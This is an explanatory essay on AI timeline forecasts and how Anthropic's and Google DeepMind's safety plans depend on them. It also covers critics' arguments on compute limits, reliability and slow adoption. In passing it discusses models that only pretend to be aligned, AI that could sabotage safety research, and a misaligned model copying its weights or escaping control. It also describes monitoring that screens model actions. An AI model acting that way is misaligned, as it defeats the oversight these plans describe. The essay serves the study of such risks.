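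In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of this and persuade the world's institutions to stop development. In slightly less pessimistic scenarios, it might call for a halt while researchers focus on safety.

A company cannot easily tell which scenario it is in, and Anthropic warned that a pessimistic one might look optimistic until very powerful systems existed. Like Leike, it looked to interpretability to expose a model that was only pretending to be aligned. It therefore divided its safety research between "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways to make models safe, and "alignment science", meaning tests of whether those methods work and will keep working. It compared the two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that looks for weaknesses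 in them.

Even with this portfolio, a short timeline is a problem, and it is most dangerous in the scenarios where safety is hardest. In an optimistic scenario, the arrival date of powerful AI matters little to alignment because the methods already exist. In an intermediate one, researchers need enough years to finish their work. In a pessimistic one, they need time to find convincing evidence of the danger and more time to get governments and rival companies to act on it. Anthropic acknowledged that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be "sudden and hard to spot" and concluded that it should act as though it might be in one unless it had enough evidence that it was not.

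Anthropic also avoided committing to a fixed sequence of research, because it expected to learn from experiments and change direction. Its motto was "Planning is indispensable, but plans are useless." But it thought that most of the important experiments needed frontier models, because many serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only in large models. Anthropic therefore had to stay close to the frontier to do its safety research, while trying not to hasten the danger it was studying. Staying close becomes more expensive with each year of progress, and a company that expects powerful AI soon has a strong reason not to fall behind even briefly.

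### The Checklist

*The Checklist*, which Sam Bowman posted in September 2024, is the most detailed published account of how these ideas might work over time. Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic. He wrote the post with colleagues' ideas in mind and had permission to share it, but he stressed that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

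Bowman's milestone was transformative AI, which he defined as AI that could replace people in every job that can be done remotely, including AI research. He assumed that if such AI was possible, it would probably arrive this decade, with business and politics not wildly different from the present. He also assumed that it could speed up AI research so much that substantially superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years. He called each assumption plausible enough to plan around, though not certain.

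The plan has three stages, which he called chapters. He matched them to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a scale of the precautions a model warrants.

**Preparation** covers the period before transformative AI, when models are at level 2 or 3 or perhaps just reaching level 4. Bowman thought that most of the work people would do fell in this period. Perhaps the top priority was to stay as close to the frontier as demanding safety rules allowed. Anthropic also had to largely solve the alignment of early transformative systems and surround them with safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a model trying to cause it. It had to protect model weights from all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and learn to write safety cases, which are reports that set out the evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances.

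**Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework** begins as models reach the milestone. They are not yet dramatically superhuman, and people can loosely follow what they do. AI greatly speeds up work on both capabilities and safety. Bowman expected this stage to begin gradually but thought it might end abruptly if AI research accelerated enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

**Life after TAI** is the stage when AI systems are broadly superhuman and may use strategies that people struggle to understand, at a pace people can't match. Bowman wrote that if Anthropic has adequate safeguards by then, it will probably be because AI accelerated safety research in the previous stage. If Anthropic has not decisively solved the main safety problems by then, it is unlikely to recover from major mistakes. Automated systems would be better suited than people to any remaining research.

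The plan depends on a short timeline in two ways. Bowman thought that safety teams must build tests for the next level of danger before they seem necessary, because good tests take many attempts and capabilities advance quickly. With twenty years to spare, a company could wait until a test was clearly needed before building it. He also left some of the hardest safety research to AI, because he expected too little time for people to do it first. This resembles Leike's plan at OpenAI and has a similar weakness, since the middle stage has to last long enough for AI to do the research and for people to check it.

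A reply to *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum questioned whether there would be a stage, as Bowman describes, in which AI greatly helps research but has not yet started an intelligence explosion. By Bowman's definition, transformative AI can already replace AI researchers, so the commenter expected it to speed up AI research more than tenfold, perhaps thirtyfold. If the commenter was right, this stage could be over before a safety team had learned to use it. Bowman could reply that people would still limit the pace because they would not trust early systems with full access to the company's code and infrastructure. The commenter thought that a competitive company would find this delay hard to accept.

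The commenter also thought Bowman's timeline was somewhat short and put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at perhaps 35%, but this made little difference to the objections. Bowman had written that by the end of the middle stage Anthropic must have "fully, perfectly solved the core challenges of alignment" or some nearly equivalent problem, and the commenter saw no concrete research programme likely to achieve this. To buy time for the research instead of racing to finish it, the commenter preferred to stop at systems just capable and trustworthy enough to take over from human experts, and then wait perhaps five years or more before building anything far beyond them. This would require some way of making rival developers wait, so the commenter wanted to use AI labour to improve the monitoring and verification of any agreement between them.

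### What the dates influence

Amodei's forecasts did not set Anthropic's main research directions. When Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, its timeline was a decade, and it was already working on interpretability, on better ways to supervise models, and on deliberately creating dangerous behaviour in small models to study it. Bowman's plan appeared a month before *Machines of Loving Grace* and assumed only a timeline of "this decade". Neither document would need to change if powerful AI came in 2029 instead of 2027.

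The specific dates matter more in Anthropic's appeals to governments. The submission set a 2027 target for new power capacity, and the policy paper of May 2026 argued that measures taken that year could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. Amodei's June essay said that Congress can take several years to act when only a year or two might remain, and called for mandatory testing of frontier models. An early date makes each request more urgent, so readers have reason to treat the dates with caution. But Amodei's case does not always depend on an early date. He wrote in January 2026 that the United States should refuse to sell advanced chips to China even if powerful AI were substantially further away.

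The research does depend on a general belief that time is short. In a 2025 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog, Bowman argued that researchers should ideally understand alignment thoroughly before they had to rely on AI that could sabotage their work, so that they could be confident that a model that seemed aligned was aligned. He thought they were unlikely to reach that understanding "in time", and even less likely to know that they had. His belief that time was short therefore affected what evidence he hoped to have and how much he would rely on imperfect checks.

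Anthropic has set at least one research goal that falls within the forecast window. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, reported Amodei as saying that the company wanted its AI model, Claude, to almost never go against the spirit of its "constitution", the document setting out its intended values, by the end of 2026. The timing fits the forecast, but a company that releases new models every few months might well set an end-of-year goal anyway.

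Even an accurate date for powerful AI would not be detailed enough for day-to-day safety planning. Bowman wanted forecasts of when each dangerous ability would appear and when each safeguard could be ready. Anthropic has to test for a dangerous ability early enough to have protections in place before a model acquires it, and the lead time needed differs by ability. A model might be able to help with cyberattacks well before it matched a Nobel winner in most fields, and Anthropic would need strong safeguards at that point even if Amodei's date was years too early.

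## Google DeepMind's premises of arrival by 2030 and approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues based Google DeepMind's safety agenda on five assumptions about how developers will build AGI, and chose safety methods to fit them. They assume that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, that AI will not stop improving when it matches the best people, that the arrival date is uncertain (the agenda does not forecast a specific year), that AI may come to speed up its own development, and that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as the inputs grow. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that some of these assumptions had been implicit in the team's research. Writing them out made him ask what evidence supported each one and when the team would have to abandon it.

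### More of the same kind of AI

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up compute and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. Albanie said that this would still include AI built without transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but not AI created by uploading human brains. Filan pointed out that a loose assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer research choices. Albanie agreed and called the current-paradigm assumption one of the looser ones in the plan.

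It still shapes the choice of methods. If AI learns by having its actions scored, safety researchers need scores they can trust even when the model is more capable than the person scoring it. Google DeepMind's answer, amplified oversight, is close to what Leike's team called scalable oversight. In one version, two copies of a model each try to point out flaws in the other's answers to a human judge, so a copy that hides a mistake can expect its opponent to expose it. Such scores would take a lot of resources to produce, and developers can score only the situations that come up in training. The plan therefore adds training on cases where the model is likely to fail, as well as monitoring, in which a lightweight system screens everything a model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a better one.

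Shah and colleagues base their expectation that the current paradigm will continue mostly on past trends. Between 2010 and 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, whereas mobile phone adoption at its fastest doubled each year. About every eight months, better algorithms also halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. For the future, Shah and colleagues rely on a study by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Epoch examined whether the growth in compute would end before 2030 because of limits on electricity, chips or data, or because of the minimum time a very large network needs to process its input. It concluded that none of these was likely to end the growth, and that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

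That model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think developers might find the money, because pay for labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output and the reward for automating it would be enormous. They add that developers' willingness to spend will depend largely on whether each intermediate model shows that scaling still works. They acknowledge that rising costs would make a cheaper paradigm more attractive, but expect the current one to keep most of the investment. They argue the case in detail only for about five years, which is roughly as far as the evidence extends.

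### Better than the best people

Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the most capable person at a task. Chess programs passed that point long ago. In 2024 the best program was rated 3643, compared with a human record of 2882, giving it an expected win rate of 98.8%. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the company and coauthor of the paper, told Fry, the company's podcast host, that human intelligence was "absolutely not" the upper limit.

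Chess and protein folding have clear tests of success, so they are weaker evidence about work such as setting a research strategy, where experts can disagree for years about which choice was better. But Google DeepMind needs only a serious possibility that AI will surpass people at everything, because its safety methods would then fail badly if they worked only on systems that people could fully understand.

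A person supervising a much more capable system would be like a spectator rating a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Google DeepMind therefore wants AI to help with oversight. AI would first assist safety researchers, then take over harder tasks, and eventually do the vast majority of the thinking in safety work. Shah and colleagues expect this handover to be a period of elevated risk, since progress would be fast and people would have little time for each decision. They also want people to be able to check the results efficiently, which Leike's plan at OpenAI depended on too.

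### What "plausible by 2030" means

Shah and colleagues assume that a broad range of AGI timelines is plausible, including short ones, which they define as Exceptional AGI before the end of this decade. They do not predict AGI by 2030. That year is also the end of the period over which they forecast compute and other inputs, and Albanie told Filan that they chose it partly because the Epoch study ran to 2030.

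The forecasts Google DeepMind cites vary widely. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to match the human brain and gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI. Two years later she moved the median to 2040 and gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2030. Large surveys of AI researchers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Tom Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and used only the history of comparable projects to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

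Shah and colleagues' case for short timelines relies most on a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In October 2024 its users gave an 80% chance that a machine would pass a version of the Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029, up from 26% in 2020. But a machine could fool most of the judges in such a test and still perform far below the top 1% of lawyers or chemists. Cotra's 15% estimate is better support for the premise, and it is enough to justify having safeguards ready by 2030.

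Past AI forecasts give little reason for confidence in any date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions made before 2015 and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

Some of the company's leaders have given their own dates. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He meant a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a lower bar than Exceptional AGI. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, said at Google's developer conference in May 2025 that he expected AGI just after 2030. Both forecasts are more definite than the paper that sets out the company's safety plan, and the plan does not depend on either being right.

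The plan keeps some variety in its research because later dates are also plausible. Albanie said that a few of the research directions would make little sense in the fastest scenarios, and that the company pursues them because it does not know which scenario it is in.

### Progress that feeds on itself

Shah and colleagues think it plausible, but do not claim it is likely, that AI systems will automate scientific research and so produce more and better AI systems, which will automate still more research. The forecasts they cite differ sharply. William Nordhaus put economic growth of 20% a year at least a century away, while Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill saw a better than even chance that AI would bring a century of technological progress within a decade. AI researchers gave a median chance of 20% to explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Estimates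 of whether automated software research could sustain its own acceleration were inconclusive.

As with the 2030 date, Google DeepMind's plan assumes only that this acceleration is plausible, and that possibility is why the company wants AI to speed up safety work as well. This sounds like OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, or the middle stage of Bowman's *The Checklist* at Anthropic, but Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to accelerate the research, not as its main aim. Filan suspected that the difference was smaller than it looked. Albanie agreed that Google DeepMind's plan would become increasingly close to those of the other two companies if AI development accelerated very quickly.

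### What approximate continuity rules out

The last assumption, approximate continuity, matters most because it allows the company to learn from one model how to handle the next. Shah and colleagues rule out large jumps and expect general capabilities to scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with the inputs. If developers went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, the company would almost certainly miss some major problem.

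In a footnote, Shah and colleagues count sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump because it would have much the same effect, provided that capabilities are accelerating relative to the inputs and not just over time. In the example from the first section, capability rose by one unit with every doubling of research input. Twelve doublings in a single year would not break the assumption, but successive doublings that brought one unit, then three, then nine would, even though no single step was a jump on its own. The footnote does not give a number for "sufficiently drastic", so people could disagree about whether the assumption had failed.

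Assuming approximate continuity lets Google DeepMind plan for the abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than for any AI that could ever exist. If its researchers see hacking skills improving, they can strengthen misuse detection in time. They can also harden the closed environments in which models run before any model can copy its own weights out. Shah and colleagues leave some dangers for later, including superintelligence and AI that edits its own weights.

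Shah and colleagues also deferred work on goal drift, in which a model learns such powerful new concepts while reasoning that its goals change and its safety training stops working. One of their reasons was that AI was poor at learning new skills on the spot, and they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since verified a 98% score on the first version by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This removes one of the reasons for waiting, although it does not show that models' goals drift, and the foundation has made harder versions. Shah and colleagues had said that the company should watch this ability for signs that the risk was becoming more plausible.

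### Which surprises the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues can accept some sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model may get much better at a task in one step, but it should not go from useless to reliable, because the harms that worry them most require complex plans, which depend on reliable performance. Surprises should be rare enough for the company to handle with reasonable effort, since it cannot run one emergency response after another. Each should affect only a narrow skill, because the model's other weaknesses would then probably stop it from accomplishing much in the real world.

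The point about reliability is more convincing for a misaligned model than for misuse. A model trying to escape its developer's control may get only one chance, whereas a criminal whose chatbot writes working attack code one time in five can keep asking and test each answer. Shah and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that modern models are often good at producing at least one correct answer when given many attempts.

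Less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, and beyond some point enough protection would be impractical for any company. Google DeepMind uses such margins in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities. In an interview published in June 2026, Shah, speaking only for himself, told Wiblin that the company does not have to repeat every such test before releasing a model. If an earlier model was well below the danger threshold, and progress is continuous, the next one should be below it too. This inference is reasonable only if the margin is larger than any jump in ability that could happen between tests.

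Shah did not extend the argument to a model's behaviour. He told Wiblin that a model could be much more "evil" than its predecessor, because small changes late in training can have large effects on how it tends to act. He therefore thought that, where the case for safety depends on a model not having bad tendencies, it is more important to test for them before each release.

### The evidence for smooth progress

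Shah and colleagues argue that, in technology generally, a single breakthrough is unlikely to cause a sudden leap when thousands of researchers are working on something, because they divide it into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks if progress requires solving them all, or adds only a small part of the total if the solutions contribute independently. Katja Grace and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning by searching history for sudden leaps in things that people were trying to improve. They found several that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Since it took an extensive search to find them, Grace concluded that the chance of such a leap in AI was fairly low. Shah and colleagues concede that the argument would not apply to a new paradigm, and they do not entirely rule out a sudden improvement from a new training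 method within the current one.

The paper then turns to measurements of AI. David Owen tried to predict models' scores on broad benchmarks from the results of models trained with a tenth of the compute, a gap of about 20 months with compute growing fourfold a year. His errors were as large as 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rule out a leap from very poor to excellent scores across the board, but a safety team would still find it hard to plan, because a model predicted to score 50% might score 70%. Samir Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments with a twentieth of its compute.

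Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied models from many developers on eight standard benchmarks and summarized the scores with principal components, which are weighted combinations chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. Three components explained the scores well, and the most important, which looks something like general competence, rose smoothly as compute grew 100,000-fold. This is the closest the paper comes to a direct test of the continuity assumption, since it compares a general measure of ability with one input, compute. It does not show whether capabilities rise as smoothly with research effort, the input that would surge if AI automated the research.

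Progress on individual tasks is less predictable. Researchers call abilities "emergent" when larger models have them, smaller models lack them, and the smaller models' results could not have been used to predict them. Shah and colleagues found that these jumps in accuracy rarely exceeded 50 percentage points. Accuracy rose from chance to above 90% in only a few cases, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had picked because language models did badly on it. Both cases involved a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute, which is rare for new models. A developer that tested at smaller compute intervals would probably have anticipated the ability.

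### Whether the jumps are real

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most reported emergence comes from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one part right, multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
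|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, progress on the same tasks usually looked smoother and easier to predict.

Shah and colleagues doubt that finding a smoother measure does much to support approximate continuity. People often care about the score that jumps, such as whether a whole cyberattack succeeds. If an attack has ten steps, a model that improves from 80% to 99% on each step goes from succeeding about one time in ten to about nine times in ten. Researchers may also identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which would make it useless as a warning. And for some tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests, there is no obvious way to give partial credit.

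They are also uneasy about elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools or cheap additional training. Most studies of emergence hold these methods fixed and change only the size of the model, so they may understate the jumps in practice. A company decides when to use a new method on its own models, but if an outsider discovered one that worked on publicly available models, millions of people could suddenly have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety. If the method also cost very little, capability would have jumped with almost no increase in inputs.

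The remaining possibility is that future AI will differ from past AI in a way that makes jumps more likely. Shah and colleagues take the idea of a threshold most seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many abilities possible at once. They reply that thresholds exist in other technologies and seldom produce discontinuous progress overall. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough, but average scores with that method still improve smoothly with scale. They call the evidence for continuity "relatively robust" while admitting that no theory rules out a jump. That evidence is much stronger for averages over many tasks than for any single ability, which is what a developer needs to know about when deciding whether a model can help build a weapon.

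### The plan in 2026

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper was still the best statement of their team's overall vision. But they described the team as "fully in the midgame" and more focused on getting safety measures into Google's products. The team had previously avoided working on the safety problems of current Gemini models because these problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now has a group, Deep Alignment, that works closely with the Gemini teams.

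One reason is to cover short timelines in which "near-future Gemini models" directly drive AI research that improves AI. In that case, the team must align the models it is about to build. Shah and Farquhar also think that current models are probably similar enough to systems that could greatly accelerate research for alignment progress to carry over. This claim goes further than approximate continuity, which concerns what models can do, not whether a method of aligning them will keep working. Shah had been cautious about this in an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He said that success in aligning current systems was not much evidence about the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing AI whose arguments people cannot follow. The two views are compatible if people can still mostly understand the first AI systems that do the work of researchers.

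Shah's own timeline is longer than the one his team plans for. He told Wiblin that AI might take about a decade to match human AI researchers, and that the first systems to do so would probably be expensive, so any intelligence explosion would build up over years. His team still prepares for near-future Gemini models because its plan is based on when such AI could plausibly arrive. He said the team usually looks three months to five years ahead and does not try to solve superintelligence in advance. If the company were not ready for a problem it saw coming, he said, it might slow down, pause or go to governments. He also said his team's role is advisory and Google's chief executive can overrule it.

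Acceleration would make such decisions harder. Filan asked Albanie what would happen if new safety measures became necessary every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that the company would keep measuring its models' research ability and reassess the risks more and more often, with AI doing much of the work. If at some point the company could not become confident enough in its safeguards, it would have to stop development. He described stopping as a consequence of the plan, not one of its founding principles.

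Google DeepMind's experience also shows that "anytime" measures can take a long time to put in place, so much of the engineering has to be finished before an emergency. The company now uses probes, small detectors that read a model's internal state, to catch misuse of Gemini. Shah and Farquhar reported that installing them was complicated because they affect many parts of Google's systems, and that it helped to have started well before they were needed. Shah told Wiblin that any change to a model can unexpectedly affect its other qualities, so a company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

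The team also worked with Epoch on a method for combining many benchmarks into one score, which now underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Shah and Farquhar say they mainly wanted an indicator of faster progress. Shah expects an intelligence explosion to show up as a bend in the line when the scores are plotted against models' release dates. Google DeepMind can use such a chart to estimate how much calendar time it has to react. To test approximate continuity itself, the company would have to plot the same scores against compute and research effort, and research effort is much harder to measure once AI is doing part of it.

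## The case that the labs' dates are too early

People who think the companies' dates are too early seldom claim that AI has stopped improving. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and his 80% range ran from three years to a hundred. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's premise, since a one-in-five chance is worth preparing for. It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's February 2025 forecast that his "country of geniuses" would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030".

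### Compute cannot keep growing this fast

Ord's main argument is that developers train larger models partly by spending more each year and partly by taking chip production away from other uses, and neither can continue indefinitely. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports that the world's AI compute triples every year, while the number of machines that print the chips grows by only about 20%.

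*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, puts the gains from better hardware at about 1.4-fold a year. More machines and better chips together would give growth of about 1.7-fold. The rest of the tripling, roughly another 1.8-fold, has to come from AI taking a larger share of the factories' output. If AI began with a fifth of that output, it would have about 36% after one year and 64% after two, and in the third year it would need more than all of it. The starting share is only an illustration, but starting with a tenth would delay the limit by just over a year.

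Ord also doubts the method behind many recent gains, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argued that it scales surprisingly poorly and mainly lets models make good use of longer thinking. Longer thinking costs money on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so fast progress in 2026 is little evidence against him.

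The LessWrong reply points out that better algorithms also multiply effective compute by about three each year. Combined with the hardware gains, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. But researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Wiblin infers from Anthropic's documents that the company considers compute a much more important input to its research than staff. If so, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

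The worry about cost has weakened. In January 2026 Wiblin argued that AI was on course to cost more than the people it replaced. He largely withdrew this claim after Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that as AI completed longer tasks, its cost stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost. That analysis covered only one benchmark of software tasks.

Wiblin expects the industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030. If powerful AI arrives by 2028, the chip shortage may come too late to delay it. The argument therefore does little to show that Amodei's dates are wrong, but if powerful AI narrowly misses them, the shortage could delay it by many years.

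### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. They learn mostly from text, which he argues cannot give them the understanding of the physical world that a small child gets by watching and acting, or the ability to plan by predicting the effects of their own actions. If he is right, the arrival date depends on when somebody invents a different kind of system, and existing trends cannot predict that.

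Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected the current approach to work but to take longer. Fortune (2025) reported his view that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what AI agents could do. He was setting a high standard, since by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire (Willison, 2025).

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within three months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% of it to agents in December. He still found that models made subtle conceptual errors and built on wrong assumptions without checking them. That autumn, guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast had been arguing that AI needed to learn continually on the job, or needed another major design change, before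 it could do significant work. Wiblin found no progress on any of these supposed obstacles in the meantime. As far as he could tell, developers had used more data and compute until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish long jobs.

Sceptical forecasts did worse in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, asked more than 1,000 of them when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer, published in September 2026, was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem that same month, although full validation could take years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of less famous unsolved problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the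 few people to predict progress like this, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The argument that still holds concerns skills that are hard to check. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord pointed out that a model can attempt a proof many times and learn from each result, but an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. He also thought AI had not yet shown that it could choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics.

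Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, has put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Wiblin reports that the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Most new cafés run by people fail too, and he was impressed that the businesses worked at all. But he knew of no public evidence on how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. If it improves performance a lot, more training of the current kind may be enough for AGI. If it improves performance only a little, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at management for years, and Anthropic's forecast would be wrong about the properties that are hardest to test.

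### Half right is a long way from reliable

Marcus objects to treating a 50% success rate as evidence that AI can do a job. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reports its best-known results at that rate, partly because its measurements are most precise there. An employer who wants to replace staff needs a success rate much closer to 100%.

Letting the model try again would help only up to a point. METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin describes it, is that at this level of difficulty a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the middle third, five attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, provided that somebody could recognise the successful attempt. More attempts could not raise it above about two-thirds.

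However, better models do complete tasks that earlier ones failed. Wiblin thinks high reliability requires several more doublings of the length of task AI can handle, and that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months. Marcus's objection therefore justifies adding a year or two to a date based on 50% success. That is a serious delay for a forecast of early 2027, but far shorter than the decades some sceptics expect. The objection would justify a longer delay if reliability stopped improving with scale or improved much more slowly outside software.

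### Slow spread through the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI methods, useful products and adoption by people and organisations each advance at their own pace. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, even if models score well on benchmarks.

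Ord describes a further delay that would affect even a superintelligent system. He compares the system to a brilliant graduate who still has to start in an entry-level job, because running a large company takes relationships, trust and experience of events such as recessions. He guesses that catching up could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. The effects of AI so far are consistent with slow adoption. Todd, who thinks most people have underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on output or employment. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy wrote in October 2026 that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit while a small minority saw "the curve going vertical".

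That small minority includes people at the AI companies, where AI could speed up research or escape control before it had spread anywhere else. Slow adoption, which Amodei also expects, therefore gives a safety team little extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply more broadly that intelligence alone does not give a system much power over the world, so people will have time to keep control. This argument concerns how dangerous an early arrival would be, and it could be correct even if Anthropic's date is also correct.

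### What forecasters outside the companies expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May. In the survey, AI counts as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

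The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. News reports tend to drop the condition, which makes the forecast look earlier than it is. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

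Forecasts on Metaculus are much earlier. Forethought reproduces a chart in which the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The forecast has since lengthened. In July 2026 the median date for the site's "first general AI system" was October 2032, more than six years away.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
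| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
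| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much of the gap is definition

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Google DeepMind cited, the researchers' date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the 69-year gap mostly reflects how the question was worded.

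Anthropic and the Institute's panel also use different definitions. A system could meet much of Anthropic's definition but fail the panel's because it was worse than a good human at managing a café. The panel's definition also sets a maximum price and isn't met until a majority agrees, which could happen some time after the system exists.

Forecasters also differ in which part of their probability distribution they report. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who coauthored the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050, so "2028" alone would be a misleading summary of his forecast.

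But people who answer the same question still disagree about more than definitions. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of Epoch AI, whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. They differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips.

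### Who has been right so far

The outside forecasters have a poor recent record. The Institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July.

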